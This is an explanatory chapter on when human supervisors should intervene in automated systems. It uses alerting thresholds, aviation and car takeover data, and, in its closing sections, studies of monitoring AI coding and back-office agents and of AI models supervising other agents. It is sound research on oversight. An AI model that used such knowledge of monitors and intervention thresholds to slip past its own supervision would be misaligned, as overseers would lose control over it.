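Each of these monitors produces a measurement, such as a gap between sensors or a level of confidence, and someone has to decide how extreme it must be to trigger an alert. Signal detection theory describes this choice. The hit rate is the share of real faults that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal intervals that trigger one. The threshold is the amount of evidence required for an alert. Lowering it raises both rates and tends to make alerts come earlier. Raising the hit rate without adding false alarms requires better evidence.

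The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the alert should sound when

*P*(evidence | fault) / *P*(evidence | no fault) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left side is how many times as likely the evidence is with a fault as without one. Each cost is the extra harm compared with the correct response in the same situation. If one interval in 1,000 contains a fault and both mistakes do the same extra harm, the evidence must be at least 999 times as likely with a fault as without one to justify an alert. If a miss does 1,000 times as much extra harm as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about one.

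In that second case, the alert should sound whenever the chance of a fault exceeds roughly one in 1,000. Most alerts will then be false even though the threshold is optimal, so a high proportion of false alerts does not by itself show that the designer chose the threshold badly. But the harm counted for a false alarm should include any effect on how the supervisor treats the next alert, which is harder to estimate than the few seconds spent checking.

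### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

The rarity of faults also limits what an accurate monitor can achieve. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *Hp* / [*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*)]

If a monitor has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and there is again a fault in one interval out of 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alerts are real. In 100,000 intervals, it detects 95 of the 100 faults and gives 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 normal intervals, so 95 of its 5,090 alerts are real. If each interval lasts a minute, the supervisor gets about three false alarms an hour and a real alert about once every 17.5 hours.

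Catching all 100 faults would barely change that proportion. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of alerts that are real to about 49 per cent, because the monitor would then give about 100 false alarms alongside its 95 hits. To do this without losing hits, designers need better evidence, for instance from an independent sensor. They can also have the monitor wait for the evidence to persist before it alerts, but this leaves less time to intervene.

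About a quarter of the runway monitors' alerts were correct, partly because the software was wrong on a fifth of the test images. Together, the monitors flagged 48 per cent of the images the software got wrong and 39 per cent of those it got right. If those rates stayed the same for software that was wrong on one image in 1,000, only about one alert in 800 would be correct. As software improves, a smaller share of its monitors' alerts will be correct unless the monitors improve too.

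### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Someone who learns that most alerts are false may respond late or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect among working controllers by analysing radar tracks around 495 alerts, each warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent.

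*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a 2009 conference paper by Wickens and colleagues, found that controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts. It found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. If false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system, these centres should have had more missed or late responses to true alerts. They also did not have more actual losses of separation. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

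This last finding probably explains the others. The controllers could see the traffic and were already managing it, so the alert served as a second opinion. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they depended more on the system to warn them but were less inclined to act on its warnings. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to an operator who cannot see the problem without the alert, such as someone overseeing a dozen drones. It also does not show what would happen if 98 per cent of alerts were false, since only about half were false here.

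Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in American en-route air traffic control centres were nuisances, as were 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the estimates cannot show whether controllers ignored true alerts. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, most of the alerts examined got no response, and many were very brief.

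In an extreme case from upper airspace in western Africa, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) attributes this partly to a misalignment in how the system combined aircraft position data from different sensors. Adding sensors can therefore create false alarms as well as catch errors. The paper also warns that when false alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard the other alarms too.

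In a laboratory study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task that resembled flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less and did better at the tracking task, which may be a sensible way to divide attention. Wickens and Colcombe still judged a system prone to misses to be worse than one prone to false alarms, and thought a higher rate of false alarms was justified.

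### Alerts that state a likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it sounds the same whether the evidence is weak or strong. A likelihood alert has several grades, such as an amber light for a possible fault and a red light for a probable one. The designer sets a separate threshold for each grade.

The earlier monitor, with 95 hits and 4,995 false alarms, could mark its alerts red or amber. If red marked a stricter threshold that gave 60 of those hits with only 100 of the false alarms, about 38 per cent of red alerts would be real. The amber alerts would contain the other 35 faults and 4,895 false alarms, so fewer than 1 per cent of them would be real. The supervisor could then tell which alerts deserve an immediate response, although the monitor would be no more accurate than before.

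The benefit depends on how the supervisor responds to amber alerts. A supervisor who ignores them all will miss more than a third of the faults that the monitor caught, while one who investigates them all will have almost as many false alarms as before. The best response may be to glance at an independent instrument, if the supervisor has one and has time to look.

There is little evidence so far that grading alerts helps. Wickens and Colcombe varied the number of alert levels and found no benefit from three levels over two, though they called for more research on likelihood alerts. Their participants were students doing a simplified task. Grading also depends on an accurate estimate of the probability of error. If a monitor bases that estimate on the system's own confidence, the system may be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation and the monitor may give no alert.

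## Is there enough time to intervene?

A correct alert can't prevent harm if it comes too late. In the 2013 Asiana crash, the low-airspeed alert came about 11 seconds before impact, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that this left the crew too little time. In *Response Timing*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw argue that a late alert has much the same effect as no alert.

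Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting all have to fit into the time available, but neither the response time nor the time available is fixed. The same pilot responds faster on some days than others, and the same fault leaves less time at 500 feet than at 35,000. The condition therefore has to be a probability:

*P*(success) = *P*(total response time ≤ time available)

The machine takes up some of the available time too. Engines need several seconds to build up thrust from idle, and the aircraft then has to accelerate. The alerting system may take many seconds to issue a warning if other alerts are already active. Haworth and colleagues want designers to count all these delays when working out how early an alert must come.

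### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the total response time follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people take roughly the typical time and a few take much longer. Let the median be 8 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm be 0.5. If the supervisor has *A* seconds, then

*P*(success) = Φ(ln(*A* / 8) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These numbers are illustrative:

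| Time available | Share of supervisors who respond in time |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 8% |
| 7.5 seconds | 45% |
| 9.1 seconds (the mean response time) | 60% |
| 15 seconds | 90% |
| 18.2 seconds | 95% |
| 37.5 seconds | 99.9% |

If a system allowed only the mean response time, four in ten supervisors would respond too late. Haworth and colleagues recommend designing for the 95th percentile, which here means allowing twice the mean. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which fewer than one response in 1,000 may come too late. Meeting it would require allowing more than four times the mean.

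Variation in the time available lowers the success rate. If the time available has a median of 15 seconds and varies as much as the response time, but independently of it, the rate falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

Response-time figures also tend to leave out people who never respond. Sherry and Bashatah could not use 13 of the 48 vehicle crashes they examined, in some cases because the driver took no action. If one supervisor in 20 never notices the problem, 15 seconds is enough for only 85 per cent of supervisors, and allowing more time could not raise that figure above 95 per cent.

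### What aviation regulators assume about pilots

Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, test pilots evaluating an autopilot fault delay their response to imitate a pilot who was not expecting it. They allow at least one second to recognise the fault, then wait another three seconds in the climb, cruise or descent, or one second on approach, before they start to recover. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to an FAA circular of July 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

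An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined these figures in 2019 after the 737 MAX crashes. GAMA's industry report *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023) summarises its findings. Manufacturers seemed to have turned the instructions for test pilots into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies to support the figures, but it did find FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect a fault, unlike test pilots, who know which one is coming and how to respond.

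The NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When Boeing assessed MCAS, the function that later pushed the nose down in both crashes, it assumed four things:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the controls.
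- Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. To check the assumptions, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the tail moved as MCAS would move it. But the simulation left out the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots felt the nose drop without the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same reading would cause in flight.

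On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the captain started to counter the first nose-down movement about 12 seconds after it began. The crew didn't discuss switching off the electric trim until after a second movement. The NTSB found that the pilots on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

Boeing expected pilots to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation, so it classed the fault as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That allowed the fault to be more frequent. FAA guidance broadly accepts a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and pilots respond in time nine times out of ten. They then fail to respond in time about once in a million hours, 1,000 times as often as the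 guidance allows for a catastrophe. A supervisor with a 90 per cent success rate reduces the risk tenfold, which is useful, but closing the gap between the two limits would take a reduction of about 10,000-fold.

### What has changed since the 737 MAX

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA (2021) said it was fully committed to addressing all the recommendations from the 737 MAX reviews.

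A law Congress passed in December 2020 bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilot response time, based on tests, analysis or other validation. But the ban applies only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review, so the law did not immediately change what manufacturers had to show.

The FAA updated its general rule on safety assessments in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The document lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, made between 1999 and 2014, but none of the NTSB's 2019 recommendations. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, tells manufacturers to consider how long pilots will take to respond, what information the crew will have and how complex the action is. It also tells them to justify their assumptions and to build in a larger safety margin if they cannot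 validate an important one. However, the guidance also states that the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. A manufacturer can therefore argue that pilots will respond in time without estimating how often they will fail to do so.

Choosing more typical pilots for tests should help. According to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the boards that evaluate training for new airliners must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience. Manufacturers have also published advice on choosing test participants, in GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). More typical pilots do not guarantee a fair test, though. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the 737 MAX's recertification.

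### How quickly pilots respond when surprised

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented airline pilots with emergencies such as stalls and wind shear in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded consistently when the emergencies came as they do in training, but more slowly and with much more variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The 2019 panel of regulators noted that even the responses to expected events took substantially longer than the FAA's figures.

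In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a simulated stall, once when they expected it and once when they did not. Surprise made them less likely to follow the recovery procedure, so a manufacturer that measures only how soon pilots first move the controls could miss part of the effect. Pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong, so such experiments probably understate the effect of surprise on an ordinary flight.

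When another aircraft comes too close, an airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issues a command to climb or descend, so the pilot doesn't have to do most of the work of diagnosing the problem. The system's designers assume that the pilot will start to respond within 5 seconds of the first command, and within 2.5 seconds if the command later changes.

Many pilots do not meet even this standard. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports on radar monitoring of pilots' responses to such commands near Boston. Only 13 per cent of responses were as prompt and as strong as the designers had assumed. In 63 per cent, the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger, so not every departure from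 the command was necessarily a mistake. Still, designers cannot count on a five-second response just because the instruction is clear.

### Takeover in automated cars

Researchers have measured far more takeovers in cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take control from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

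Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also faster. A driver whose car has not asked for help in months lacks that recent practice and may take over more slowly than they did.

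Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. The lognormal model above shows the same pattern if the median rises and the log standard deviation stays fixed. Doubling the median from 8 to 16 seconds would double the time needed to cover 95 per cent of people, from about 18 to 36 seconds. A distraction that adds two seconds to the average can therefore add considerably more for the slowest drivers.

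Drivers also take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. In the simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who faced no emergency took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control. Some of that delay was probably voluntary, since a driver who sees no danger may finish a sentence before taking the wheel. An average that mixes urgent and relaxed takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how quickly drivers can take over.

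A later meta-analysis of 51 experiments, by Weaver and DeLucia (2022), confirmed that doing other tasks impairs takeovers, especially tasks that use the same abilities as driving. It found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse, and no benefit from extra information the car gave drivers during the takeover. The weak result on warning time does not show that time is unimportant, because the studies contain few cases where time runs out. Experimenters usually choose warnings long enough for most participants to take over.

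In some crashes, the driver has too little time to intervene. Sherry and Bashatah analysed ten rear-end collisions involving cars with some automation. In seven, the driver would have had to brake harder than 0.7 *g* (seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) to avoid the collision. They judged intervention impossible in these cases, so closer attention after the hazard appeared would not have helped. In the other three, harder braking could have prevented the collision. Because the sample contains only crashes, we cannot use it to estimate how often drivers face a hazard that they have no time to avoid.

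### Having the controls without understanding the situation

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button to take over, but understanding the situation takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. Their accuracy about positions stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

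Drivers can also take time to regain steady control of the vehicle. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. A driver can therefore take over in three seconds but drive badly for the next half-minute, without being fully aware of the traffic.

The copilots of Air France 447 were likewise at the controls but had not diagnosed the problem. Extra alerts can lengthen the delay. The NTSB points out that in a highly integrated aircraft, one failure can set off alerts in every connected system, which makes it harder for pilots to find the original fault or choose the right procedure. It recommended tools that show pilots which action to take first.

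A designer has to consider two deadlines. The supervisor must stabilise the system before it causes harm, and must understand the situation before making any decision that depends on that understanding. A simple holding action can let the supervisor stabilise the system before diagnosing the problem. For example, when airspeed readings are unreliable, memorised pitch and power settings let a crew keep the aircraft flying safely while they look for the cause. Without such an action, the supervisor has to diagnose the problem in time to prevent harm.

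### When people cannot respond fast enough

The simplest remedy is an earlier warning. In the worked example, an alert 7.5 seconds sooner would raise the success rate from 45 to 90 per cent. Haworth and colleagues suggest warning pilots of an unstable approach, which often comes before a dangerous loss of speed. Earlier warnings usually produce more false alarms.

The system can also act more slowly. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* detects a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and can brake with deceleration *a*. The driver then has

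*d* / *v* − *v* / (2*a*)

seconds to start braking. If the obstacle is 150 metres away and the car brakes at 0.7 *g*, a driver at 108 kilometres an hour has about 2.8 seconds. At 72 kilometres an hour, the driver has about 6. Reducing the speed by a third more than doubles the time, because the car covers the distance more slowly and also needs less of it to stop. A car that slows down when its sensors become less reliable gives its driver more time before anyone knows whether there is an obstacle ahead.

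Operators have more time to intervene when an action can be reversed. If an air-defence crew can abort a missile in flight, they have until shortly before impact, rather than until launch, to recognise a friendly aircraft. The extra time is useful only if new evidence can arrive during it and somebody is still looking. Operators must also be able to undo the effects of a command as well as the command itself. For example, a pilot who cancels a mistaken descent cannot undo a collision that has already happened.

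If none of these gives a person enough time, the remaining option is for the machine to put itself in a safe state. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires this when a driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request, then come to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. Some airliners can fly a collision-avoidance command automatically. In 2016 an automatic ground-collision system pulled an American F-16 out of a dive after its pilot had lost consciousness.

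Automatic protection can also cause the accident, however, as MCAS did. Whether automatic action is worthwhile depends on how often the trigger is right and how often a person would have coped without it. Let *p* be the share of triggers that are real, *s* the chance that the supervisor would respond in time, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *C* the harm from an unnecessary automatic action. If the automatic action always works when needed, and the supervisor would do no harm after a false trigger, the machine should act when

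*p*(1 − *s*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With 7.5 seconds available in the worked example, *s* is 0.45. If half of all triggers are real, automatic action is worthwhile when the loss is more than about 1.8 times the harm from a false activation. If only 2 per cent are real, as with the monitor for rare faults in the previous section, the loss has to be more than about 89 times that harm. With 15 seconds available, the threshold rises to about 490 times, because the supervisor would usually have intervened in time without help. Automatic action is therefore easiest to justify when people have very little time and the trigger draws on independent evidence.

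A system's fallback state must actually be safe. A car can stop, but stopping in a motorway lane exposes it to the traffic behind. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its safe state may be level flight, which depends on working sensors and enough height above the ground. An air-defence battery may have no safe state at all, because holding fire protects the target if it is a friendly aircraft but leaves the people below exposed if it is a missile.

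## Should a supervisor step in early or wait for more evidence?

A supervisor who has time to intervene still has to choose when. Stepping in at the first sign of trouble leaves the most time to act, but the supervisor then has the least evidence that the system needs help. Waiting makes the judgement more reliable, but the situation may get worse in the meantime.

Dekker and Woods studied this choice in 1999 with the kind of people who would have to make it. They used the example of Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and make them responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. No such airspace existed, so they gave four working air traffic controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher mock pages from future controller handbooks to prepare them. The group then worked through incidents together.

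### The aircraft that lost its radio

In the incident that Dekker and Woods describe most fully, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft began transmitting the code for a radio failure. It had just reported starting a climb, and then its altitude reports stopped as well. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could already be at 37,000.

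Nobody could say where the aircraft would go. One controller expected the crew to land at the nearest suitable airport. Another expected them to fly to the start of their planned approach and circle there until their estimated arrival time. The official procedure for radio failure indicated only what the crew might do. Someone suggested asking the airline's dispatchers, who might be able to tell from the engine power settings whether the aircraft was climbing, but this would have taken a lot of coordination.

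The group went on to consider what they could do, starting with the most forceful option:

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | It would be "a mad scramble", with perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Let crews choose their routes but announce each manoeuvre first | A controller busy with an emergency could not deal with all the messages |
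| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do, and mixing the two kinds of control could bring aircraft together |
| Warn the incoming crews about the aircraft | Controllers could not tell them where it was going |

They agreed on none of these. One controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they knew so little, and another suggested that the incoming crews would have a better view of the aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays. The controllers were responsible for handling exceptions, but they had removed themselves from control of this one. Their reasoning was also doubtful, because those displays get another aircraft's altitude from its transponder, and this aircraft had stopped reporting its altitude.

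### When, how broadly and how deeply

Dekker and Woods found that controllers were making three choices at once: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from each crew. Each choice limited the others. If controllers intervene early, they do not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many. This slows traffic, overloads the controllers and annoys pilots who can see no reason for it. If controllers wait, they know which aircraft are in danger but have to give them detailed orders quickly. They have time to do this for only a few, while the rest keep choosing their own routes through the same airspace.

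Dekker and Woods call this choice a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify, but by the time the need is clear, it may be too late to do anything useful. They expect practice to help only marginally, because the conflict comes from how the work is divided. The choice is easier when a mild intervention is available. In one situation, controllers suggested telling aircraft in general which airspace to avoid, which they thought would be easier than directing each one. A restriction like that can cover many aircraft early without taking much authority from any crew.

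An automatic alarm moves the decision about when to step in from the controller to whoever sets the threshold, who faces the same dilemma. A low threshold will flag conflicts that the controller already knows the crews can handle, while a high one means the controller takes over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Either way, the machine does all the work before the alarm and the person does all of it afterwards, which is why Dekker and Woods prefer a machine that reports its growing difficulty as it works.

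Supervisors may also struggle to learn from experience when to intervene. If a controller turns two aircraft away from each other and they pass safely, nobody finds out whether they would have passed safely anyway. Dekker and Woods suspect, from their conversations with practitioners, that this produces a cycle. A close call makes controllers step in earlier, then a long run of uneventful interventions lets them drift back towards waiting until there is another close call.

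The study is good evidence that the three choices depend on each other, and weaker evidence that controllers could not avoid the trade-offs between them. Only six people took part. The radar picture was static and there was no time pressure, because the researchers wanted participants to consider as many possibilities as they could. A group with those instructions will probably find an objection to every proposal, whereas a controller alone with moving traffic might have given an order. Without time pressure, the study also could not measure the consequences of delay. However, the same trade-offs appeared when the researchers tried other problems, including turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

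### Weighing evidence against delay

Decision theory offers a way to compare the two risks. Let *p* be the probability that the system needs help, *L* the loss if help comes too late, and *C* the harm done by a needless intervention. Suppose that stepping in now would certainly work. Waiting would settle whether help is needed, but with probability *w* any help would then come too late. Stepping in now costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average and waiting costs *pwL*, so waiting is better when

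*w* < [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C* / *L*]

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system needs help, and stepping in too late is 100 times as bad as stepping in needlessly. The supervisor should then wait only if the risk that waiting makes a needed intervention too late is below 9 per cent. If the chance that help is needed rises to 50 per cent, the limit drops to 1 per cent. Both limits assume that waiting will settle whether help is needed. In practice, more evidence rarely does, so waiting is less valuable than this calculation assumes.

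The formula always identifies the less harmful option, but both may be harmful. In the case of the lost radio, intervening early would have disrupted a stream of rush-hour traffic, and intervening late might have failed. The controllers also had no good estimate of any of the quantities in the formula.

Kerstholt (1994), in *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, tested how people handle this trade-off under time pressure. Thirty students looked after a simulated athlete whose fitness appeared as a line on a screen. When the line fell, the athlete either had a medical problem and would collapse without the right treatment, or would recover unaided. Students could ask about symptoms before choosing a treatment, but the line kept falling while they asked.

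In earlier experiments with this task, people waited until fitness fell to a certain level, however fast it was falling. Like an automatic threshold alarm, this strategy left less time for diagnosis when fitness fell quickly, and more athletes collapsed.

In the 1994 experiment, false alarms made up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the declines. When false alarms were more common, students started diagnosing later, worked through the information more slowly and performed worse. Starting later is partly reasonable, since a lower *p* favours waiting, but working more slowly is harder to defend because waiting has already used up some of the time for diagnosis.

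A supervisor can also act first and learn from the result, as a doctor does when prescribing an antibiotic and watching whether the patient improves. Kerstholt cites a 1987 study by Kleinmuntz and Thomas in which people mostly diagnosed first, even though acting first would have given better results. Practice may not change this. In a companion study, *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie*, Kerstholt (1994) found that training without instructions on how to approach the task did not lead people to the best strategy, although well-trained people coped better with time pressure. Acting first makes sense when a wrong action would do little harm and the action's effect shows quickly.

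Gathering evidence takes attention as well as time. In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, participants supervised four subsystems of a ship and generally neglected to monitor them while diagnosing a fault.

### When one error makes another more likely

How likely a system is to need help also depends on what it has done recently. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents' errors come in clusters because an agent's mistakes become part of the information it works from. In one recorded session, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place and, about three minutes later, wrongly reported that a setup step was missing.

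They describe this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A simple version is

error rate at time *t* = *μ* + Σ *α* e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/*τ*)

where *μ* is the background rate, *tᵢ* are the times of past errors, *α* is the amount each one adds, and *τ* sets how quickly that addition fades. As an illustration, suppose the agent normally makes one error every 100 minutes, each error adds four times that rate, and *τ* is three minutes. Just after an error, the rate is five times its normal level. Three minutes later it is about 2.5 times normal, and after ten minutes it has almost returned to normal. A recent error is therefore a reason to take over or check closely now, but a weaker one later.

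Yan and colleagues used AgentLogs, a collection of records from coding agents on GitHub, to see whether past errors help predict new ones. They fitted their model to 85 sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. They compared it with a model that accounted for the project, the type of AI and the length of the session so far, but not earlier errors.

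Including past errors in the model improved the log-likelihood of its predictions of when errors would occur by about 10 (90 per cent interval 3 to 17.6). This is a modest gain, making each of the 52 errors about 1.2 times as likely under the model on average. Past errors also improved predictions in a second dataset, ODCV-Bench, which has 950 runs of agents on tasks with competing goals.

The evidence for clustering is tentative. Only 23 of the 52 errors followed an earlier one in the same session. A previous test on 26 of these sessions found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance, and the researchers enlarged the test set after exploring the data. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, not because one error causes the next. An error is a reason for a supervisor to look more closely in either case, but correcting it prevents later errors only if it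 would have caused them.

Yan and colleagues then used a simulation to work out when a person should take over. A learning program switched control between an autonomous AI and a more reliable but more expensive human, and each handover carried a fee. The program scored better than leaving either in control throughout. In runs that began with the AI in control, the human's share of the time rose from 1 to 74 per cent as the tendency of errors to trigger further errors increased from 50 to 150 per cent of its standard strength. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75 to 125 per cent of the standard cut that share from 76 to 14 per cent. When handovers cost more, the program tended to leave control with whoever had it, so the best decision depended partly on who was in control.

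These results come only from simulation and depend on assumptions, including that human checking weakens the spread of errors and that the supervisor observes errors promptly. A supervisor who misses a run of silent errors will think the period has been quiet and may hand control back at the worst time. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection would let errors accumulate before a takeover and could make sustained supervision more valuable. Their model also does not cover emergencies, because it controls how likely a handover is over a period and cannot trigger one immediately.

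### The harm of needless intervention

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the harm that needless interventions can do when AI agents are at work. They trained another AI model, a "critic", to predict whether an agent would fail. When the critic expected failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and made it try again, or added a warning. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time.

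The interventions still did harm. On a set of research questions, one agent succeeded 64 per cent of the time when left alone and no more than about 38 per cent of the time with the critic. Two other agents lost between nothing and about seven percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. If *p* is the share of tasks the agent would fail on its own, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful tasks that it ruins, then intervention helps only when

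*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In a pilot test with a simulated household robot, intervention rescued about 12 per cent of tasks that would have failed and ruined about 56 per cent of those that would have succeeded. Intervention could therefore help overall only if the agent failed more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent failed about 89 per cent of the time, and intervention helped slightly.

On the research questions, the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. It would often abandon the answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions. For one agent, allowing interventions only after the fifth step worked about as well as the best-tuned critic, but not intervening at all worked better than either. But these interventions told the agent only that it was probably failing, not what to do instead, and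 a supervisor who supplies the right action should ruin fewer good runs.

Stepping in too soon can also do harm. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. In each system, they could redirect the robot once by marking a point for it to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

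Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot time to free itself. Intermediate and experienced operators improved on the robot's performance alone. Novices were about as confident as the experts, but on average they did not improve the robot's performance, and some made it worse. In one tunnel system, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there came near the end of the mission, and few participants recognised and corrected it.

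Patience may not explain all of the experts' advantage, because they also chose better directions for the robot. Only five experts took part, and the limit of one intervention made an early mistake unusually damaging. Repeated interventions carry a different risk, at least for swarms of robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes "neglect benevolence", which arises because a swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for the next. An operator who sees no immediate improvement and issues another command may be interrupting a recovery.

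### AI supervisors with one chance to intervene

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of intervening, using AI models as the supervisors. The agents they supervised did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it with another. It could intervene once per run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail.

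To score an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment, made the replacement and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention, without the successes the agent would have had anyway. Five supervisors each saw 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

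| Supervisor | Intervened on failing runs | Gain in success on failing runs | Intervened on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

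The supervisors stepped in on almost every failing run but rescued fewer than half of them, so choosing the right moment and action was harder than deciding to intervene. Needless interventions did almost no harm, since the agent usually finished the task anyway. The average effect on successful runs ranged from zero to a gain of 0.8 points.

Canale and Soulis also apply a five-point penalty for each interruption. Even for GPT-6 Luna, which raised the most false alarms, the published averages imply that intervening would be worthwhile if more than about 3 per cent of runs were heading for failure. In the household-robot pilot, that threshold was 82 per cent. The tasks and agents differed, and so did the interventions. A single specific replacement action is probably much less disruptive than repeated warnings or forced retries.

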